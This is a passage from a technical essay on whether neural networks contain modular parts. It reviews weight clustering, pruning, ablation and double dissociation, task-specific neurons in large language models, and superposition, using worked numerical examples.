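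The researchers also trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. After pruning, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled versions, and on average they were slightly more clustered than networks trained on real digits (n-cut of 8.75 versus 8.88). The effect disappeared on a larger set of noise images that the networks failed to learn. Clustering therefore seems to come from learning, but it can appear even when there are no meaningful subtasks to learn.

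Larger networks gave mixed results. Six well-known image networks, trained by other people on the large ImageNet dataset, were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. The margins were often small, such as 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50. A VGG network trained on a smaller set of photographs was more clustered than all its shuffles after both dropout and pruning (6.34 against 7.98), but not after either one alone.

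### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters behave like parts. They compared the neurons of each cluster in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Unusually many clusters were important, meaning that removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random groups did. But a typical cluster wasn't important in every network. In the dense digit networks, removing one reduced accuracy by roughly a quarter more than removing a random group did, while in the VGG network trained on photographs it reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random group did.

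Hod and colleagues also generated images designed to excite a whole cluster at once. If a single image can do this, the neurons probably respond to related things. The clusters usually scored better than random groups on this test, though in the dense networks the average advantage was about 5% at most. There was almost no sign of clusters for particular categories. Removing a cluster tended to affect the categories more evenly than removing a random group. If these clusters have functions, they are more likely to detect features that many categories share than to recognise one digit. They present the method as a way to find groups worth investigating, since it doesn't identify what a group does.

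A neuron may also belong to more than one functional group. Lange and colleagues grouped the neurons of small dense networks by how they responded to inputs, and then by how they affected outputs. Methods of the same type mostly produced similar groups, but the input-based and output-based groups had little in common. Neurons that respond to similar information can contribute to different outputs, so a cluster of connections could match one grouping and not the other. Lange and colleagues also cite evidence that even extremely sparse connections between modules don't guarantee that the modules do separate jobs.

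### Tasks with known parts

Nobody knows what the right modules would be in a network trained on digits or photographs. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) avoided this problem by building tasks from known pieces. In the simplest task, a network received four binary inputs and produced four outputs. Outputs 1 and 2 depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 depended only on inputs 3 and 4. An ideal network for this task would have two halves with no connections between them.

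The researchers trained dense networks, with a small L2 penalty, until they gave the right answer for every possible input. To measure the link between an input and an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the results. Links within each half of the task were significantly stronger than links between the halves in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three hidden layers at any of the three widths tested.

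A second task required a shared intermediate step. Four inputs fed three logic gates, which fed two more, and 16 outputs reused those two. A network with hidden layers of three and two neurons could learn the task, but wider networks spread the computation across nearly all of their neurons, however many they had. So standard training found correct solutions that showed no visible trace of the task's structure, even though that structure was simple and the L2 penalty favoured small weights.

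Pruning recovered much of the tasks' modular structure. Patil and colleagues repeatedly removed the weakest connections and retrained the network, stopping when it could no longer match its original accuracy. This separated the two halves of the first task. On the second task, it usually revealed the two shared gates but not the three before them, which had dense connections of their own. Removing whole neurons before removing connections revealed both levels of gates.

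The full method also worked on images. When the network had to classify two digits separately, the method produced two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder task, the network had to calculate three logical functions of two digits. The method usually found modules for the three outputs, and in deeper networks it also found modules for the two digits, but it seldom separated the neurons in the middle. It was also less successful on tasks whose parts shared many inputs.

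These results are evidence that dense networks can hold modular solutions and that ordinary training often doesn't produce them. They are weaker evidence about how the original networks worked. Each round of pruning included more training, so the final modules may not have existed, even in hidden form, in the network before pruning.

### Large weights with little effect

The original networks may also have been more separate than their weights suggested. Suppose an input reaches an output through two hidden neurons. Both receive it with weight 1 and behave identically, but their output weights are 3 and −3. The path measure gives 1·3 + 1·3 = 6, although the input has no effect because the two contributions always cancel. Patil and colleagues' networks answered every case correctly, so changing an irrelevant input never changed an answer. Either the cross-links were too weak to matter or their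 effects largely cancelled.

The n-cut has the same weakness because it also uses absolute weights. Two strong edges can cancel if the neurons they come from always rise and fall together. Ignoring biases causes a similar problem, since a neuron with a very negative bias might never activate, but its connections would still count at full strength.

The rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons is an even more basic problem. In the six-node example, rescale neuron c by a factor of ten:

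```
     c   d             e    f
a   40   1       c   0.4  0.1
b   10   4       d     1    4
```

The n-cut of {a, c, e} and {b, d, f} rises from 0.40 to 0.56, and the best split is now {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, at 0.41. The method finds different modules even though the network computes the same function.

When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they fixed the overall size of each hidden neuron's input weights and bias so that a network couldn't lower its score by rescaling alone. This makes scores comparable across rescaled copies of a network, but the fixed size is still a convention and doesn't measure how much a neuron affects the output.

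### Clustering in transformers

Weight-based clustering has not separated language models cleanly either. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) describe the clusters in pretrained networks, including a small language model, as "highly enmeshed". Some more recent studies build their graphs from connections other than weights.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) clusters the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, linking two heads when the method selects at least one of three communication channels between them. It scores the result by modularity, Q, the share of link strength inside groups minus the share expected by chance. In the six-node example before rescaling, 80% of the strength is inside the two groups and 50% would be expected by chance, so Q is 0.3. GPT-2's heads formed five communities with a Q of 0.283. All five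 induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, were in the same community in each of ten runs. That grouping is meaningful, but attention heads are already separate units in the architecture, so the method's success with them doesn't help us divide the MLP blocks.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, clustered MLP neurons in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They linked neurons that mattered on the same prompts, ignoring the weights between them. For each of about ten million prompts, they scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the model's top prediction to that neuron, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They connected pairs that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict,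 and searched the graph for communities. The score avoids the rescaling problem, because scaling up a neuron's activation scales down the sensitivity by the same factor.

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changed the probability of the model's preferred word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. When the researchers instead removed all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except these six and four others that matter on a large share of all prompts, the probability changed by only 0.08.

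Thousands of communities passed tests of this kind on some prompts, but together they covered only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled membership. Even on a covered prompt, a community may account for only one layer's contribution to the prediction. Requiring one community to account for at least 12 layers cut coverage to 3.3%. A language model classified 42% of the communities as completing common phrases such as "each other", and under 4% as handling retrieval or computation.

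Shilov and colleagues caution that the remaining prompts may depend on groups their method missed. The method analyzes only the last token of each prompt, and the communities it finds depend on the choice of text. At each setting, it assigns every neuron to at most one community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Running the search at six settings and pooling the results allowed some overlap and raised coverage from 5.7% at the best single setting to 10.3%.

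## Modules found by removing neurons

With clustering, researchers first find a group of neurons and then study what it does. They can also start with an ability, such as arithmetic, and look for the neurons whose removal damages it. This approach defines functional modularity causally, so a module is a group of neurons whose removal damages one ability and leaves the others intact.

### Double dissociation

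Suppose that a network does arithmetic and grammar, and that a researcher removes two groups of neurons in turn. The accuracies are invented.

| | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90% | 90% |
| Without group A | 45% | 88% |
| Without group B | 87% | 50% |

The result for group A is weak evidence by itself, because arithmetic may just be more fragile and suffer first from any damage. The result for group B rules that out, because grammar suffers there and arithmetic doesn't. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and have long looked for it in patients with brain injuries.

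Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They point out that researchers usually settle for selectivity, meaning that a neuron responds more to one task than to another. But a neuron can be selective for one task even though removing it causes an error only on the other. Suppose that a neuron takes the value 10 on an arithmetic problem and 1 on a grammar problem, and adds half its value to the score of the right answer. If the right answer leads by 12 in arithmetic and by 0.3 in grammar, removing the neuron cuts the first lead to 7 and turns the second into a deficit of 0.2, so the network gets only the grammar problem wrong.

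Saha and colleagues found a real case in recurrent networks, which process an input over many steps. They trained the networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and compared two unrelated ones, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with a tanh nonlinearity, 30% of the neurons looked specialised for one of the two tasks, but removing them gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00 because the unintended damage outweighed the selective effects. With a softplus nonlinearity, 74% looked specialised and the score was 0.59. Removing subspaces instead of neurons produced a double dissociation even in the tanh networks.

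A double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two modules, either. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives a counterexample. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, Plaut trained a network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, using feed-forward connections, which pass signals onward, and recurrent connections, which feed them back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words and benefited more from the recurrent connections. Cutting the recurrent connections therefore hurt performance on concrete words more, while cutting the feed-forward connections hurt performance on abstract words more. The network used the same connections for both kinds of word, to different degrees, so neither kind had its own module.

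Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages a network at random hundreds of times, a few lesions will happen to impair arithmetic most and a few others grammar. Comparing the results with those from removing random groups of neurons, and testing on new examples, helps guard against this. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation can't, in general, reliably reveal structure, and that each case needs other evidence too.

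### Keeping only the weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for functional modules among weights. They argued that several computations can share a neuron as if it were a wire, while each uses different weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 90%.
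3. Adjust these probabilities until the network does well on one sub-task, with a penalty for keeping weights.
4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 50%, and delete the rest.

The resulting mask can only keep or delete weights. If it could also rescale them, it might teach the network something new.

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, with an extra input to select the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. When the researchers applied the addition mask to a dense network and set the extra input to multiplication, the network tended to add instead. This shows some specialisation, but the measured overlap partly depends on how many weights each operation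 used. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many as addition, so even if it used every addition weight, the shared weights would make up only 26% (1/3.8) of all the weights used by either operation.

In a second experiment, the network received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. A programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. Csordás and colleagues gave the dense network one pair at a time during the analysis, so that both sums could in principle use the same weights. They then inverted each mask, deleting exactly the weights that one of the sums needed:

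| Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |

This is a clear double dissociation between two copies of the same function. The network had learned addition twice, in separate modules that an engineer would not have chosen. Across the two experiments, weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network computed. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the second pair would have to reach the adder in the same format as the first, and in an ordinary network the weights that move information also transform it.

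Because a mask is trained, it could find weights that can do a task but that the full network doesn't rely on. The inverted masks help check for this, and deleting the weights did hurt performance on the task. The researchers did something similar with convolutional networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. They trained one mask on all ten categories and others with one category left out. Each time, the network lost much of its accuracy on the missing category and little on the rest. Without the weights specific to airplanes, it mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found almost no sign of clusters for particular categories, but they had grouped neurons by their connections, without using the categories.

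### Four kinds of task in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on modern language models. It covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks from four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

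Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. After "The keys on the table", for example, the next word should be "are", while after "The key on the table" it should be "is". The researchers scored every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer:

score = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the original answer would change if the neuron's value rose slightly. A neuron with the value 3 for "keys", 1 for "key" and a gradient of 0.2 scores (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two prompts and affects the answer. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

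To test the neurons chosen for one task, they changed those neurons' values while the model did a second task. They set each neuron to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the second task's prompt. The table gives averages over the six models. Overlap is the number of neurons that two tasks share, divided by the number that either uses. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

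| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all the tasks, the overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them, and the losses were 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. Losses were larger within domains than across them for all four domains, but the difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning. When the researchers clustered the tasks by shared neurons, without using the domain labels, they largely recovered the four domains (a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

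The tasks in a domain also use similar words, which could explain the grouping. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, and the best of four measures scored only 0.39. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks and fails the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated the language tasks from the reasoning tasks, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. These are good controls, but the first compares only the prompts, and arithmetic tasks also have similar answers. Some of the shared neurons may simply make the model more likely to output a number.

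This is evidence against a strong reading of premise 4, the claim that ordinary training never rewards separation. These models' training didn't penalise using many neurons, yet some separation appeared. Han and colleagues suggest that separation reduces interference. A model reading a detective novel may have to reason about motives and bullet trajectories at once, and mixing the two would corrupt both. Separate neurons would also let training improve one skill without disturbing another. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

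### Where a module ends

The percentages are less impressive as evidence of separate units. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so even closely related tasks mostly rely on different ones. Tasks from different domains share about 6%, whereas two random selections of 0.1% of a model's neurons would share only about 0.1% of their members. The domains are therefore far more separate than one might expect in a dense network, but they still overlap much more than independent parts would.

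The cut-off of 0.1% is also a choice. Han and colleagues tried four, measuring overlap in all six models and loss of accuracy in one, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

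If each domain had a module with a clear boundary, some cut-off should capture nearly all the neurons that the domain depends on and almost none that the others depend on. None of the four cut-offs does this. Removing the neurons selected by a strict cut-off leaves most of the domain's ability intact, while removing those selected by a loose one damages all the other domains. Specialisation is strongest in the top-ranked neurons and declines gradually down the ranking.

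The size of the effect also depends on how the neurons are changed. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used mean ablation on Qwen2.5-32B instead, the loss within domains fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. Zero ablation gave similarly small losses. Neurons still mattered more for their own domain, but the model mostly worked without them, either because other neurons carry the same information or because later layers compensate for the damage. The selected neurons help determine which answer the model gives, but other parts of the model also help produce it.

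These modules are better understood as statistical tendencies. A neuron that matters for one arithmetic task is more likely to matter for another, and less likely to matter for grammar. That could help an auditor decide where to look first, but the auditor still couldn't ignore the rest of the network. In a payroll program, by contrast, someone checking `income_tax` can ignore most of the code.

Other methods produce sharper boundaries by requiring them. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each prompt in a set. They then divided the neurons and prompts into groups, pairing each group of neurons with one group of prompts. Their algorithm maximises the product of the average activation within these pairs and a score that penalises very small groups. It moves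 one neuron at a time to the best group, does the same for the prompts, and repeats until nothing moves.

When the 7-billion-parameter model's neurons were divided into ten groups, each group was clearly most active on its own prompts. Using only the average activation of each group, a simple classifier identified a prompt's category about 75% of the time, compared with 61–73% for groups from standard clustering methods. In the 3-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of groups from ten to twenty split a module for algorithmic programming into several, including one for analysing and debugging code.

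However, Yu and colleagues require every neuron to belong to exactly one module, which they describe as a simplification. Even a neuron that the network uses equally for all prompts must be assigned to one. The researcher also chooses the number of modules, and every number Yu and colleagues examined gave groups with plausible labels. Their main results are based on activation and include no removal test, so they show that the modules are selective, but not whether any module could break without affecting the others.

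### Neurons that every task needs

Some neurons seem to matter for every kind of task. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual ability. They looked for neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four prompts, then removed more and more of them until the model broke down. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any row or column of the matrices in an attention or MLP block.

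The resulting "keystone neurons" usually made up less than 0.2% of all neurons. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had 90, or 0.0072%. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71% to 0, and its scores on mathematics, multilingual and coding tests also fell to 0. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left its general knowledge accuracy at 71%. Repeating the search with different prompts found mostly the same keystone neurons.

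Zero ablation alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the scores also fell to 0 when Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron's value with its average over a response. But the general knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right. A model that scores 0 has probably stopped producing usable answers, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether its knowledge of history is separate from its knowledge of chemistry.

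A model can have both keystone neurons and modules. In the same way, deleting the code that reads files would break every part of a payroll program, but `income_tax` would still be a separate function. The modules can't be fully independent, though, because no part of the model works without the keystone neurons. To run the arithmetic neurons outside the model, someone would have to extract the keystone neurons too.

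Han and colleagues' method could easily miss neurons like these. A neuron's score is multiplied by the difference in its value between two prompts, so a neuron with the same value on both scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Ji and colleagues found that keystone neurons have high values that vary relatively little, so many of them may score low. The small overlap between domains therefore applies to neurons that distinguish one answer from another, not to shared neurons whose values stay constant.

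### A test at the decision boundary

The formal test by Lee and colleagues puts numbers on how well a classifier's parts must reproduce the whole and how much they may share. They identify inputs near a decision boundary by the margin between the two highest category scores. An input with scores of 5.1 and 4.9 is close to a boundary, while one with scores of 9 and 2 is not. They used the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins and set three conditions:

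- The reassembled parts may disagree with the original network on at most 10% of these inputs.
- Any two parts may overlap by at most 50%, counting the units they share as a fraction of the units that either uses.
- Each part must leave out at least 30% of the original units.

The SAVED procedure builds one part for each category. It freezes the weights and learns which neurons or channels to keep, aiming to remove half. The training data include artificial inputs very close to a boundary between categories. SAVED finds these by taking two inputs that the network classifies differently and repeatedly halving the distance between them. To classify a new input, the reassembled network picks the category whose part gives the highest score.

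Only one combination of network and task passed, although Lee and colleagues summarise the results as a success for language models and a frequent failure for vision models. A small version of BERT, an early language transformer, passed when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Its parts disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the boundary inputs, and the largest overlap was 36%. The same kind of network failed when sorting news stories into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two vision networks, the convolutional ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, failed in every configuration on small photographs because their parts either disagreed too often with the original or were nearly identical to each other.

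Lee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture. They suggest that BERT stores information about each category in a few specific places, while vision networks spread it over many shared features. The evidence doesn't isolate architecture as the cause. BERT passed one task and failed another, so the task matters, and DeiT failed despite being a transformer. The vision networks also differed from BERT in their training and data. To explain the news result, Lee and colleagues suggest that with only four categories, each part has to cover a wider range of material, but they note that the two text collections differ in other ways.

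The outcome also depends on the limits. BERT would have passed on news stories if the limit on disagreement had been 25%, and failed on encyclopedia entries if it had been 5%. The limit on overlap is particularly loose. Two random halves of a network overlap by about 33%, since they share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters. The largest overlap in the network that passed was 36%, so its parts may have been hardly more distinct than random halves. Passing could mean that each category has its own mechanism, or that the network has enough spare capacity for many different halves of it to perform the task. Failing is also inconclusive, because a different procedure might find parts that SAVED did not.

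## When different functions share the same neurons

Clustering and ablation usually assign whole neurons to parts. If two functions use all the same neurons, these methods may find one part or none, even if the functions never interfere with each other. Researchers have several easily confused terms for neurons that do more than one thing. Of these, only superposition implies that the layer has too few dimensions to give every feature its own independent direction.

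### Four terms for shared neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from neuroscience in which neurons must represent sixteen items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. With sixteen neurons, each item can have its own. Eight neurons are enough if four represent shapes and four represent colours. Four are enough if each item gets a binary code from 0000 to 1111. People call both of the smaller codes distributed, but they are very different: the eight-neuron code keeps shape and colour separate, while the four-neuron code fails when two items appear together, because 0001 and 0010 combine into 0011, which is the code for a different item.

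The four terms are:

- Distributed coding, in which a pattern across many neurons represents one property.
- Mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, such as the colour of a stimulus and the rule currently in force.
- Polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as dogs and French text.
- Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap.

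Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can have other causes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Features can have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons, so that one neuron responds to several features. Random starting weights can also put several features on the same neuron even when the network has more than enough neurons, and some kinds of regularisation or noise then keep them there. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

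Mixed selectivity can be useful. Suppose a later layer has to detect when exactly one of two properties, a and b, is present. It can't do this with a weighted sum of one neuron for a and one for b, even with a threshold. If a third neuron is active only when both are present, the sum a + b − 2·(both) works. Shi and colleagues cite measurements by Rigotti and colleagues in the prefrontal cortex as evidence that real neurons mix variables in this nonlinear way, which lets a simple readout make more distinctions. A neuron for "both" depends on two properties, and changing the axes won't assign it to just one.

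### Two functions that a rotation separates

Suppose that two functions each need to store one number, a and b, and that the network stores them like this:

```
neuron 1 = (a + b) / √2
neuron 2 = (a − b) / √2
```

A later layer can recover both numbers exactly:

```
a = (neuron 1 + neuron 2) / √2
b = (neuron 1 − neuron 2) / √2
```

If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons have the values 2.83 and 1.41. The table shows what the later layer recovers after different removals.

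| Removed | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The direction for a | 0 | 1 |
| The direction for b | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron harms both functions, so removing individual neurons will never reveal a double dissociation. Clustering the weights wouldn't help either, because all four weights have the same size, 0.71. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and flip one of them, one axis carries only a and the other only b. To remove a, we switch to the new axes, set the value for a to zero and switch back. The neurons then have the values 0.71 and −0.71, and the later layer still recovers b as 1.

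This example contradicts premise 2 of the argument against natural parts, which was that many connections cross any boundary one could draw. That holds for the boundary between the two neurons, but nothing crosses the boundary between the two directions. The example is consistent with the other premises. The parts have the weak boundary that premise 1 requires. Premise 3 still applies because the architecture does not single out the 45-degree angle, so somebody has to work it out from the trained network. I chose the weights by hand, so the example is not evidence about what training rewards.

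The example works in the residual stream, but it would fail after a ReLU whenever b is larger than a, because the ReLU would set neuron 2's negative value to zero.

### Three features in two dimensions

No change of axes can fully separate features that outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through a simple example, which also appears in trained toy networks. Three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

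```
w₁ = ( 1.0,  0.00)
w₂ = (−0.5,  0.87)
w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The network adds up the directions of the active features. To read a feature, it multiplies the total by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, the reading for feature 1 is 1, and the reading for feature 2 is 1·(−0.5) + 0·0.87 = −0.5. That −0.5 is interference, because feature 2 is absent and its reading should be zero. A ReLU removes it:

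| Active features | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the result is exact. With two, the ReLU sets the absent feature's reading to zero, but both active features read half their true value. A different readout could correct this by subtracting the lowest of the three pre-ReLU readings from each and multiplying by two thirds, which turns 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into 1, 1 and 0. With all three features equally active, the directions cancel and the total is the same as if none were active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

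Rotating the plane doesn't change the angles between directions, so every overlap stays at −0.5. Stretching or skewing the plane can't remove all the overlaps either, because the three directions still add up to zero. Since w₃ is always minus the sum of the other two, any linear reading that gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2 must give −1 for feature 3.

Removing a feature cleanly is also harder than in the rotated example. If we delete the direction for feature 1 while only feature 2 is active, the reading for feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.75. It is safer to subtract w₁ multiplied by feature 1's reading after the ReLU, which is zero here, so nothing changes. Sparse autoencoders, which try to undo superposition by learning a dictionary of directions, allow this kind of removal.

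The example counts against premise 1, that a natural part needs a boundary few connections cross. All three features overlap, but each can be read perfectly as long as they never occur together, so the overlap in the weights overstates how much they interact in practice. Premise 2 still holds in a stronger form, because every choice of axes leaves some overlap. The example doesn't affect premises 3 and 4.

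### Why sparse features share dimensions

Sharing makes sense when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each of which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network could keep one feature and drop the other, which gives an average squared error of p. It could also store the features in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, and read them with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both outputs are 0, so the average squared error is 2p². If each feature is present 5% of the time, sharing has an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping one. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

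The ReLU is essential here. According to Shi and colleagues, the best linear readout explains only half the variation in each feature, however sparse the features are. A linear probe could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network can recover almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements by itself. Their model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

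x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features are more important than others, so errors on them cost more. With five features and two dimensions, the results depended on sparsity:

- When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
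- At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

A linear version of the model kept only the most important features, one per dimension, at every level of sparsity. The difference comes down to how each model pays for overlap. When a single feature i is active with value 1, and another feature j has importance Iⱼ, the interference costs

linear: Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²
with a ReLU: Iⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

In the linear model, any overlap between features adds error. With a ReLU, negative overlap adds none, and a slightly negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps too. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have an overlap of 0.31, and the trained models used negative biases in that arrangement. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features and distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap but some are still missing, from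 full representation, where all of them are represented.

These results strengthen premise 4, which says that ordinary training never rewards keeping computations separate. In these models, training rewards overlap, because representing a larger number of sparse features reduces the error. The exception is features that tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The model gave the features within each set nearly perpendicular directions. Training thus separated the features that would otherwise have interfered most often, without any explicit reward for separation.

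The toy models are weaker evidence about real networks. Elhage and colleagues chose the features and their sparsity, whereas nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. They called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their results do agree with some earlier observations. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, as expected if the more abstract features there are rarer. But polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, and some researchers now argue that superposition was the wrong explanation.

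### Computing with shared neurons

A layer stores features and also computes new ones. Elhage and colleagues studied such computation by giving a network 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, this would take 200 neurons, two per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When features were present at least 30% of the time, each neuron handled a single feature. At 1%, some neurons handled one feature and others handled many, and at 0.1% every neuron handled many.

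In a smaller network, they traced how the sharing worked. One type of neuron computes something like this:

neuron = ReLU(2a − ½b)

The neuron sends half its value to the output for |a| and twice its value to the output for |b|. If b is −1 and a is absent, the neuron's value is ½, so the output for |b| receives the correct value of 1 and the output for |a| has an error of only ¼. If a is 1 and b is absent, the neuron's value is 2, so the output for |a| receives the correct value of 1 but the output for |b| has an error of 4. A second neuron corrects that error by pushing the output for |b| far below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero. Neither neuron makes sense by itself, and an experimenter who removed the second one would conclude that it was important for b, although it responds to a.

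*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a design for a harder task, detecting every pair of active properties among many. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 properties. The shared design works as follows:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the properties.
2. Give it a bias of −1, so that it is active only if at least two of its properties are present.
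3. To check for a particular pair, average all the neurons connected to both members.

Suppose each neuron is connected to a tenth of the properties. If only properties 1 and 2 are present, every neuron in the average for that pair has the value 1. If properties 1 and 7 are present instead, only the neurons also connected to 7 are active, so the average is about 0.1. The two cases are easy to tell apart when few properties are present at once. The required number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of properties, even if the properties are in superposition. However, these results are for very large networks. For inputs that are not in superposition, one of the formulas includes the eighth power of a logarithm. Shi and colleagues calculate that this power is about 25 billion for a million properties.

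There are also limits on how much a network can compute this way. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons an architecture needs if its weights can be set to compute any chosen list of k pairs, in any order. The core of the argument is a count. There are k! possible orders, so the weights must hold about k·log₂k bits of information to specify one. A network with a fixed number of n × n weight tables, and a fixed number of bits per weight, holds some multiple of n² bits. So n must be at least about

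√(k log k)

Adler and Shavit also gave a design that needs about √k·log k neurons, which is close to this limit. Equivalently, the limit means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, or roughly 7.5 million for 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants. Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, since n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n if few are active at once.

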